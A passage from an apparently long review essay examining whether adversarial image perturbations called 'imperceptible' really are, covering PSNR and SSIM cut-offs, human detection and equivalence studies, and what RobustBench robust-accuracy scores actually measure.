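The choice of network also affects the measured distance. Laidlaw and colleagues report that AlexNet gives distances about twice as large as ResNet-50 does, so they used a budget of 0.5 with AlexNet and 0.25 with the ResNet-50 model under attack. Even so, the model kept 53.8% accuracy when its own activations defined the budget and only 2.4% when AlexNet's did. In the first case, the attack must change the model's answer while barely changing its activations, which is difficult for reasons unrelated to human vision. The researchers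 mostly use AlexNet to compare models, because it matched human judgements best and provides the same measure for every model.

LPIPS also has no natural detection threshold. Only an experiment can show how often viewers notice a change at a distance of, say, 0.5, and the result holds only for the screens, viewing times and attacks tested. Laidlaw and colleagues accept that the true limit of visibility may differ between images, but they train with the same budget for every image.

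Visible-difference predictors are better suited to estimating thresholds, and researchers have tried to combine them with learning. Hammou and colleagues tested two versions of ColorVideoVDP that add a neural network to the vision model. On plain backgrounds, they scored 0.67 and 0.26, compared with 0.89 for the original. Feather and colleagues found, using pairs of distortions, that vision models without a learned part can also be fooled.

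## The evidence papers give for imperceptibility

Researchers who call a perturbation imperceptible often give no evidence for it. When they do, the evidence ranges from a sample image to an experiment with hundreds of people. A survey by Sen and colleagues included 27 papers that used pixel norms, each with more than 100 citations. None of the 27 offered evidence that the norms match human perception.

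The closest thing to a newer audit is the literature review in *SCOOTER*, which presents a framework for testing with people whether altered images look real. The review covers unrestricted attacks, which have no pixel-norm limit. It names three papers that do not evaluate image quality, six that rely only on computed measures, and seven that asked people. The studies that asked people usually left out information readers need to judge them, such as how the researchers chose the number of participants or dealt with inattentive ones. The review gives examples rather than a full count, so it can't show whether practice has improved since 2019.

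### Norms and sample images

The weakest evidence is the norm itself. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) write that most attacks keep perturbations within a range "to ensure they remain visually imperceptible". Even *SCOOTER* describes norms as guaranteeing imperceptibility and unrestricted attacks as lacking it. But people detected some of the perturbations at 8/255 in all three detection studies described earlier, so a norm limit does not guarantee that a change is imperceptible.

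A printed example is slightly better evidence, because readers can look for themselves. Guo and colleagues show a photograph of a robin before and after a change of up to 4/255, and their caption calls the change imperceptible.

In *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021) score a model by its average accuracy over all budgets up to a maximum. For CIFAR-10 they set the maximum at 16/255 because, they argue, people can see larger perturbations. As evidence, they point to sample images in which the change at 16/255 is "barely detectable". They also report scores with a maximum of 30/255, beyond which they judge that people would no longer recognise the class.

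A figure shows only a few images, at a size set by the page or screen. Enlarging a 32×32 photograph can be enough to make an invisible pattern visible. Researchers also choose which images to print. When the *SCOOTER* team ran two published recolouring attacks, the false colours were more prominent than in the original papers. The team suggests that the earlier researchers may have picked flattering examples, or that the more robust model in its own study required larger changes. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues avoided picking flattering examples by printing randomly chosen ones.

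### PSNR cut-offs that cannot fail

Many papers support a claim of imperceptibility with a computed measure of image quality and a cut-off. The most common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

RMSE is the root-mean-square change in code values. A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and halving every change adds about 6 decibels.

An L-infinity budget sets a minimum PSNR. If no entry changes by more than 8 code values, the RMSE can't exceed 8, and the PSNR can't fall below 20 × log₁₀(255/8), or 30.07 decibels. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

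| Budget | Lowest possible PSNR |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1 dB |
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB |
| 8/255 | 30.07 dB |
| 16/255 | 24.0 dB |

A perturbation within 8/255 always passes a peak signal-to-noise ratio cut-off of 30 decibels, and one within 2/255 always passes a cut-off of 40. Reporting that images passed such a test therefore adds no evidence beyond the budget itself.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples*, Nakajima, Maeda and colleagues (2025) present a defence that uses brain scans of people looking at unaltered photographs. They assume that adversarial versions would have produced almost the same brain activity, so they need the perturbations to be invisible. Citing an earlier study, they say that people can't perceive changes when PSNR is above 40 decibels and SSIM is above 0.985.

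They then report averages for four attacks at 2/255. The PSNR values are between 43.3 and 44.6 decibels, but no attack at this budget could have scored below 42.1. The attacks could have failed the SSIM test, and they only just passed it, with averages from 0.985 to 0.989. Since the lowest average is right at the cut-off, some of the individual images probably fell below it.

Nakajima and colleagues may still be right that most people would not notice these changes. Laidlaw and colleagues found that people rarely detected changes at 2/255, but the PSNR figures can't replace such evidence from people.

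### Where the cut-offs come from

The two cut-offs resemble ones used for different measures in image compression. In *A Fast Noniterative Visually Lossless Compression of Dental Images Using AGU-M Coder*, Krylova, Kryvenko and colleagues give thresholds of 0.985 for multiscale SSIM, about 41 decibels for PSNR-HVS-M, and 36 decibels for ordinary PSNR. PSNR-HVS-M is a version of PSNR that accounts for masking and other properties of human vision. If someone did apply a PSNR-HVS-M cut-off to ordinary PSNR, that made the test stricter, but every image perturbed at 2/255 would still pass.

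Even within compression research, the choice of measure matters a great deal. For one complex part of a dental X-ray, Krylova and colleagues found that the ordinary PSNR cut-off would allow about 40-fold compression, while the PSNR-HVS-M cut-off, which they trust more, would allow only about 15-fold. They also had seven dentists rate X-rays, but the question was whether the images were good enough for diagnosis. The dentists noticed minor changes in some compressed images that were still usable.

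Kwon and Baek (2026), in *Empirical analysis of adversarial robustness in 3D Gaussian Splatting*, use a much looser cut-off of 30 decibels, which they call the "commonly accepted perceptibility threshold" without citing a source. They altered photographs that software combines into a 3D model of a scene, and report PSNR values of 36.35 and 37.12 decibels for two scenes. At their stated budget of 16/255, PSNR can fall to 24 decibels, so it was at least possible for their images to miss the cut-off.

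A PSNR of 30 decibels corresponds to a mean squared error of one thousandth of the maximum, so one pixel in a thousand can change from black to white. In a photograph of 1600×1200 pixels, about the size Kwon and Baek used, adding a white square of 43×43 pixels to a black background would keep the PSNR above 30 decibels.

Their attack was also designed to concentrate its changes on foreground objects, while PSNR averages the error over the whole image. An overall PSNR of 36.35 decibels corresponds to an RMSE of about 3.9 code values. If all the change fell on a tenth of the image, the RMSE there would be about 12 code values and the local PSNR about 26 decibels, which is below the cut-off.

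The largest change in each image averaged about 0.19 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 48 code values, three times the stated limit. Kwon and Baek add that visual inspection confirmed the images were indistinguishable from the originals, but they describe no test with observers. Their main finding, that the perturbations barely harmed the 3D model, would be no less impressive if people could see the perturbations.

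A stricter cut-off on PSNR would not solve the problem, since viewers noticed banding even in videos with a PSNR above 40 decibels.

### A benchmark that avoids the claim

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, are more careful. Their benchmark tests programs that detect AI-generated images, and its main part contains 72,000 adversarial images, 24,000 at each of three budgets. They measured how far each one was from its original:

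| Budget | Average SSIM | Average LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Every image at 8/255 would pass the 30-decibel test, but their average SSIM is far below 0.985. The same images can count as imperceptible or as plainly altered, depending on which cut-off an author picks.

Eddoubi and colleagues point out that a low LPIPS distance shows low measured distortion but cannot establish that people would miss the change. They therefore decline to call their own perturbations imperceptible, though they use the word in their abstract for such attacks in general. At 8/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS was 0.07, almost as large as the average, so some images changed much more than others by this measure.

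A cut-off could be more meaningful if researchers calibrated it with people. *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* proposes doing this for any measure by using databases of human ratings to convert the measure's distances to a common scale, then measuring people's detection threshold on that scale. The team could then calculate, for example, how far a picture must rotate before each measure predicts that people will notice. None of the leading measures made humanlike predictions, so even a calibrated cut-off may not hold for a new kind of change.

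### Why failing to find detection proves little

Asking people directly is better, but a small study can easily miss a visible change. Suppose ten people each make ten forced choices between an original and an altered picture and pick the altered one in 55 of the 100 trials. Guessing would often produce a score that high, so an ordinary significance test would find no evidence that anyone saw the change.

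However, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%. The true rate could be 50%, which would mean that nobody can see the change. It could also be close to 65%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, roughly the sensitivity that Laidlaw and colleagues' results imply at 4/255. If researchers treat a nonsignificant result as proof of invisibility, they have an incentive to run small studies, which are the least likely to detect anything.

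An equivalence test starts from the assumption that people can detect the change more often than some negligible rate, and looks for evidence against this. Researchers choose that rate in advance, such as 55% correct in a forced choice. With only 100 trials, people would have to score 46% or lower to show at the usual 5% level that the true rate is below 55%, and pure guessing would produce such a score only about a quarter of the time. The study would need about 1,100 trials to give a truly invisible change a 95% chance of passing, and probably more in practice, because repeated answers from the same person are not fully independent.

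When people rate images on a scale, altered images could score lower or higher than real ones, so researchers run two one-sided tests (TOST). One test has to rule out that the altered images score lower by more than the margin, and the other that they score higher by more than the margin. The images count as equivalent only if both tests succeed.

### Six attacks under an equivalence test

*SCOOTER* used this procedure to test six unrestricted attacks. Three change colours, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator, to produce an altered version of a photograph. Of the 599 people invited through Prolific, 346 gave usable ratings, with 50 to 74 people for each attack.

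Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the modified image in at least five of six pairs. They then judged 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The team mixed in six attention checks. Three were badly distorted images that anyone should rate as modified, and three contained written instructions to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two or more checks was excluded.

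Screening is especially important in an equivalence test. People who click at random give real and altered images similar ratings, which makes an attack look more successful than it is. Colour-blind participants could have the same effect when the attack changes colours. More than 100 people failed the colour-vision test even though all had reported normal colour vision. The team thinks some of them were not paying attention.

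An attack would count as imperceptible if the average ratings of its images and of real photographs differed by no more than 0.2 points. All six failed:

| Attack | Method | Images that fooled the model | Real photographs | Altered images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
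| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

The data strongly support a difference larger than 0.2 for every attack. Even the smallest difference is more than five times the margin, and the p-values for the test that failed all round to 1.000. Failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove that a change is visible, because the study may be too small.

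AdvPP's images came closest to looking real but rarely fooled the model. Participants who saw them also gave lower ratings to real photographs, presumably because the subtler changes made them suspicious of every image. This drop in ratings would not have been visible if the study had shown only altered images.

cAdv is the recolouring attack that Bhattad and colleagues had described as imperceptible. The two studies asked different questions, and *SCOOTER*, the later one, told people to look for modifications. *SCOOTER* also attacked a model trained to resist perturbations of 4/255, which may have forced the attacks to make larger changes. The team checked whether their images also fooled four ordinary models, and found almost no relationship between how well the images fooled those models and how real they looked. This doesn't show how visible the changes would have been if the attacks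 had targeted an ordinary model instead.

The margin of 0.2 doesn't correspond to any particular detection rate, because the team derived it from how much the average rating of real photographs varied in simulated samples from the first three experiments. If 5% of an attack's images looked definitely modified and the rest looked exactly as real as ordinary photographs, the average rating would fall by only about 0.15 points, and the attack could still pass in a large enough study.

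Participants also never compared an altered image with its original. An attack could therefore pass if its images looked unmodified on their own, even if people could have told them apart from the originals in a direct comparison.

Computed measures were a poor substitute for these ratings. When the team combined eight of them into one score, NCF came first, although people found it the most obvious attack. Among 15 measures that compare each altered image with its original, even the most consistent rarely reached a rank correlation of 0.3 with people's ratings.

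The team also tried GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which cost about $5 per attack, versus about £215 for a study with people. It flagged about 90% or more of the images from four attacks, but only 61% from ACA and 29% from AdvPP. Such a model can quickly detect an obvious attack, but if it doesn't flag an image, that is not good evidence that people would miss the change.

### What a sound claim must state

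Researchers who claim that a perturbation is imperceptible should report what task the observers did, whether they could see the original image, and how long they could look. They should also report the attack, the target model, the budget, the set of images, and the viewing conditions listed earlier. For a yes/no task, they should report the false-alarm rate as well as the hit rate.

The researchers should choose the margin before they collect data, explain why detection below it would not matter for their purpose, and report a confidence interval. They should also report how much visibility varied between images, because the changes can be obvious in a few images even when average visibility is low.

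With invented numbers, such a claim might read, "Forty observers compared 200 photographs with versions this attack altered by up to 2/255. They had unlimited time and used a calibrated screen at 60 pixels per degree. They picked the altered version in 51% of trials, and the upper confidence limit of 53% is below our margin of 55%."

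## What robustness benchmarks measure

RobustBench gives each model one main score, its robust accuracy. On the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, this is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly even after a fixed set of attacks has tried to fool it with changes of up to 8/255. An image xᵢ with label yᵢ counts towards the score if

model(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ the attacks try, where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

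Robustness benchmarks don't involve human observers. A claim about changes that people can't see therefore needs further assumptions, some much weaker than others.

### How RobustBench scores a model

The attacks come from AutoAttack, a suite of four. Two follow the model's gradients in many small steps, one searches for the smallest change that makes the model predict another class, and one tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients. An image counts only if the model classifies the original correctly and all four attacks fail.

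Croce and colleagues demonstrate part of the procedure on 50 CIFAR-10 images. Their example model classifies 46 correctly before any attack. One gradient attack fools it on 19 of those and a second fools it on one more, which leaves 26 of the 50 correctly classified, or 52%. A simpler attack on the same images had left 58%, so relying on it would have made the model look more robust. The model scores 59.53% on the full test set, and the difference from 52% could easily be due to chance with only 50 images.

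The leaderboard generally accepts only models that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't run an optimisation for each image. Models that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without being much more robust.

### The leading scores in 2026

The first row below comes from RobustBench's leaderboard in April 2026. The others come from a February copy of its model list on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

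| Dataset and budget | Top model, unaltered images | Top model, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Bartoldson and colleagues built the top CIFAR-10 model, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked first in June. In July, *VanillaBench* noted that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024.

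The leaderboard is missing some higher scores that researchers have published elsewhere. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images.

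### What the failures show

The top CIFAR-10 model loses about 20 percentage points of accuracy under attack. Describing this as a failure under imperceptible changes assumes that every change within the budget is invisible. The table below compares how often people noticed changes, in the same/different study by Laidlaw and colleagues, with the AutoAttack results that Redgrave and Czajka report for two CIFAR-10 models of the same design.

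| Budget | Pairs that people called different | Ordinary model, accuracy | Adversarially trained model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.1% | 93.6% | 83.9% |
| 2/255 | 7% | 5.6% | 76.0% |
| 4/255 | 11% | 0.03% | 66.3% |
| 8/255 | 39% | 0% | 45.5% |

The assumption hardly matters for the ordinary model, which fails on nearly every image at a budget of 2/255. At that budget, people reported changes only slightly more often than they did for identical pictures. The original finding that ordinary classifiers fail under changes people can barely see therefore holds up well.

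The adversarially trained model, by contrast, loses 8 points at 2/255, about 18 at 4/255 and 38 at 8/255. More than half of the loss occurs between 4/255 and 8/255, where people also begin to notice many more of the changes. Attributing all 38 points to imperceptible changes overstates the loss they cause almost fivefold if only changes up to 2/255 count as imperceptible, and about twofold if changes up to 4/255 count.

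These factors are rough. People missed many individual changes at 8/255, so some of the later failures also involve changes that people wouldn't see. The people also judged ImageNet photographs, while the models classified much smaller CIFAR-10 images. In the study of bird photographs, people spotted most of the changes at 4/255 and 8/255, which further weakens the case for calling such changes imperceptible.

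### What the successes show

Some imperceptible changes lie outside the budget, so a score of 73.71% does not show that a model resists imperceptible changes on about 74% of images. The rectangle that Sen and colleagues added to a photograph of a cat went unnoticed even though it was well beyond all three budgets. The model that Laidlaw and colleagues trained for L-infinity robustness failed almost completely under small pixel shifts that people mostly missed.

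Lowering the budget would make a model's failures more informative but its successes less informative, because even more of the changes that people don't notice would fall outside the budget.

The same conclusion also assumes that the attacks find every error within the budget. Human studies have no bearing on this, but the leaderboard's own corrections do. RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved:

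| Model | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues' model | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same model with MeanSparse added | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| A model based on a neural differential equation | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse is a step added to a trained model to suppress small variations in its internal signals. Under AutoAttack it seemed to improve the best model by 1.6 points, but stronger attacks showed that the modified model was slightly less robust than the original. *VanillaBench* still lists the uncorrected 75.28% as the top score.

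Robust accuracy is an upper limit on a model's robustness within the budget, and certified accuracy is a lower limit. Certified accuracy counts only the images for which a program can prove that no change within the budget would make the model wrong. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) measures it on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255. For one small network on the leaderboard, the certified accuracy is 32.24% and the AutoAttack accuracy is 32.64%, so the attacks missed very little. But that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

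Results outside the leaderboard need more careful reading because researchers sometimes shorten the test. To save computing power, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* attacked a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and used 40 steps per attack instead of the usual 100.

### Which attackers need small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers have to keep their changes small, and found no compelling example of one who needed the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original.

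Borji argues in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that someone who alters a traffic sign to mislead a self-driving car doesn't need the alteration to be invisible. Nobody checks every image in a system that processes millions of them, which weakens the usual reply that a person would notice the change and report it. Borji also thinks that the small perturbation budget has held back research by encouraging people to adjust existing kinds of network instead of looking for new ones.

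Few of the attackers discussed earlier needed their changes to be strictly invisible, so the argument about attackers is persuasive. The argument about research is harder to assess because nobody knows what researchers would have built with a different benchmark.

A fixed score also counts all errors equally. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, note that labelling a malicious program as harmless is much worse than the reverse. They propose a table that rates the harm of each mistake, with one entry for each pair of true and mistaken classes, and train models to avoid the more harmful mistakes. Their method addresses the attacker's goal, which a pixel budget leaves out.

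### The case for a fixed norm budget

Zhang and Evans use an L-infinity budget. They accept that Lp distances are a poor measure of visual similarity, but they find "visually indistinguishable" hard to define rigorously. They hope that results from this simple problem will later help with more realistic ones.

A precise problem also makes progress measurable. On RobustBench, the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% at 8/255, compared with 73.71% for the current leader. Both scores come from the same four attacks and the same budget, so the gain of almost 30 points is real progress on this problem, whether or not people can see the image changes. According to RobustBench's website, this kind of robustness has also proved useful elsewhere, for example in adapting models to new tasks and making their decisions easier to interpret.

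Another defence is that a model must resist small norm-bounded changes to have any wider robustness. If a model is supposed to resist every change that keeps the label, it must resist those inside the budget too, and a single failure on one of them proves that it falls short. This argument holds only for changes inside the budget that do keep the label or, if the goal is to resist invisible changes, only for those that people can't see.

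On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, people notice some of the changes and label some of the attacked images differently from the originals. A model can therefore have the properties we want without scoring 100%.

The necessary-condition argument is stronger for programs that detect AI-generated images. Eddoubi and colleagues describe their benchmark for these programs as "necessary, not sufficient", meaning that a program that fails it is not robust, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks. The correct label depends on where the image came from, which a perturbation doesn't change, even at 32/255. Visibility still matters to an attacker who wants the image to look untouched, but it doesn't affect the label.

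Even a valid necessary condition does little to show which of two imperfect models is more robust overall. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy artificial fog, which is visible but usually doesn't change the correct label. The ordinary model classified 74.4% of the images correctly, compared with between 22.0% and 38.8% for three models trained for L-infinity robustness. Fog is an unusually bad case for such models, and Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training helps on average across many types of corruption. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of leading ImageNet models from RobustBench, argues against another such inference in its title.

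### Three budgets with three different winners

Redgrave and Czajka give a clear example of how the budget can decide which model looks best. They trained ResNet-50 networks to recognise 200 species of bird, using several methods and a training budget of 8/255, and tested them with AutoAttack at four budgets. In their own method, the training attacks leave the important parts of each image alone. PART, an earlier method, does roughly the opposite and reduces the budget for unimportant parts. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs:

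| Training method | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their method, with computed maps of the important parts | 57.2% | 44.0% | 31.7% | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| PART | 46.7% | 38.0% | 30.1% | 17.5% | 4.2% |
| Standard adversarial training | 34.6% | 27.8% | 22.2% | 13.4% | 4.6% |

Of these three, their method is best at 2/255, PART at 4/255 and standard adversarial training at 8/255. A benchmark that used only 8/255 would put standard training first, although it does worst on unaltered images and at every smaller budget. (A fourth method, which trains on milder attacks, beat all three at 2/255 and above.)

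The visibility study used the same collection of bird photographs, so the budget that favours standard training is also the one at which people saw the changes most often. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that robustness at small budgets matters more. That makes sense if a person checks the images, but if nobody does, as in Borji's example, visible attacks are just as dangerous.

### Better ways to report robustness

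Measuring accuracy at several budgets would reveal changes in ranking like these. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) plots accuracy against budget, and Borji recommends similar curves that extend well into the visible range. The extra testing needn't take much computation. A change that fits within 2/255 also fits within 4/255, so an image that the model misclassifies at the smaller budget doesn't need to be tested again at the larger one. At large budgets, though, researchers need to check that people would still give the original label, or they will count correct answers as errors.

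The curve should start with accuracy on unaltered images and include an ordinary model for comparison, so that readers can judge whether the added robustness is worth the lost accuracy. Across the leaderboard's four main tracks, *VanillaBench* found that robust models scored on average 4 to 14 points lower on unaltered images than ordinary models with the same architecture.

A benchmark can also count an image as correct only if the model withstands several kinds of attack, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points for ten leaderboard models, which suggests that a model can score well under one norm and still have serious weaknesses under another. The figure needs checking, because the paper credits some of the models to the wrong sources. A combined score doesn't solve the visibility problem, since each attack still needs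 a budget, and one budget that is too large can largely determine the score.

Researchers could instead choose budgets at which people detect changes equally often. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, people called 11% of image pairs different at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and 12% at an L2 budget of 1,200 on the 0-to-255 scale, so these two budgets match fairly closely. RobustBench's two CIFAR-10 budgets, L-infinity at 8/255 and L2 at 0.5, probably don't. People called 39% of pairs different at the L-infinity budget. Scaled up to a 224×224 image, the L2 budget becomes 3.5, or about 890 on the 0-to-255 scale, which lies between budgets at which people called 8% and 12% of pairs different.

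By this rough estimate, the leading L2 score of 84.97% measures robustness to much less visible changes than the leading L-infinity score of 73.71%. An L-infinity budget near 4/255 would make the comparison fairer. The two budgets would match in visibility only for similar attacks and viewing conditions, and someone would first have to repeat the human study on CIFAR-10 images to establish the match.

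The easiest improvement is to stop calling the changes imperceptible. Croce and colleagues describe their leaderboard as a set of "well-defined tasks", and a score can be reported in equally well-defined terms: "Under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8/255, the model classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly." The benchmark remains just as useful for comparing models, and anyone with the model can check the statement.
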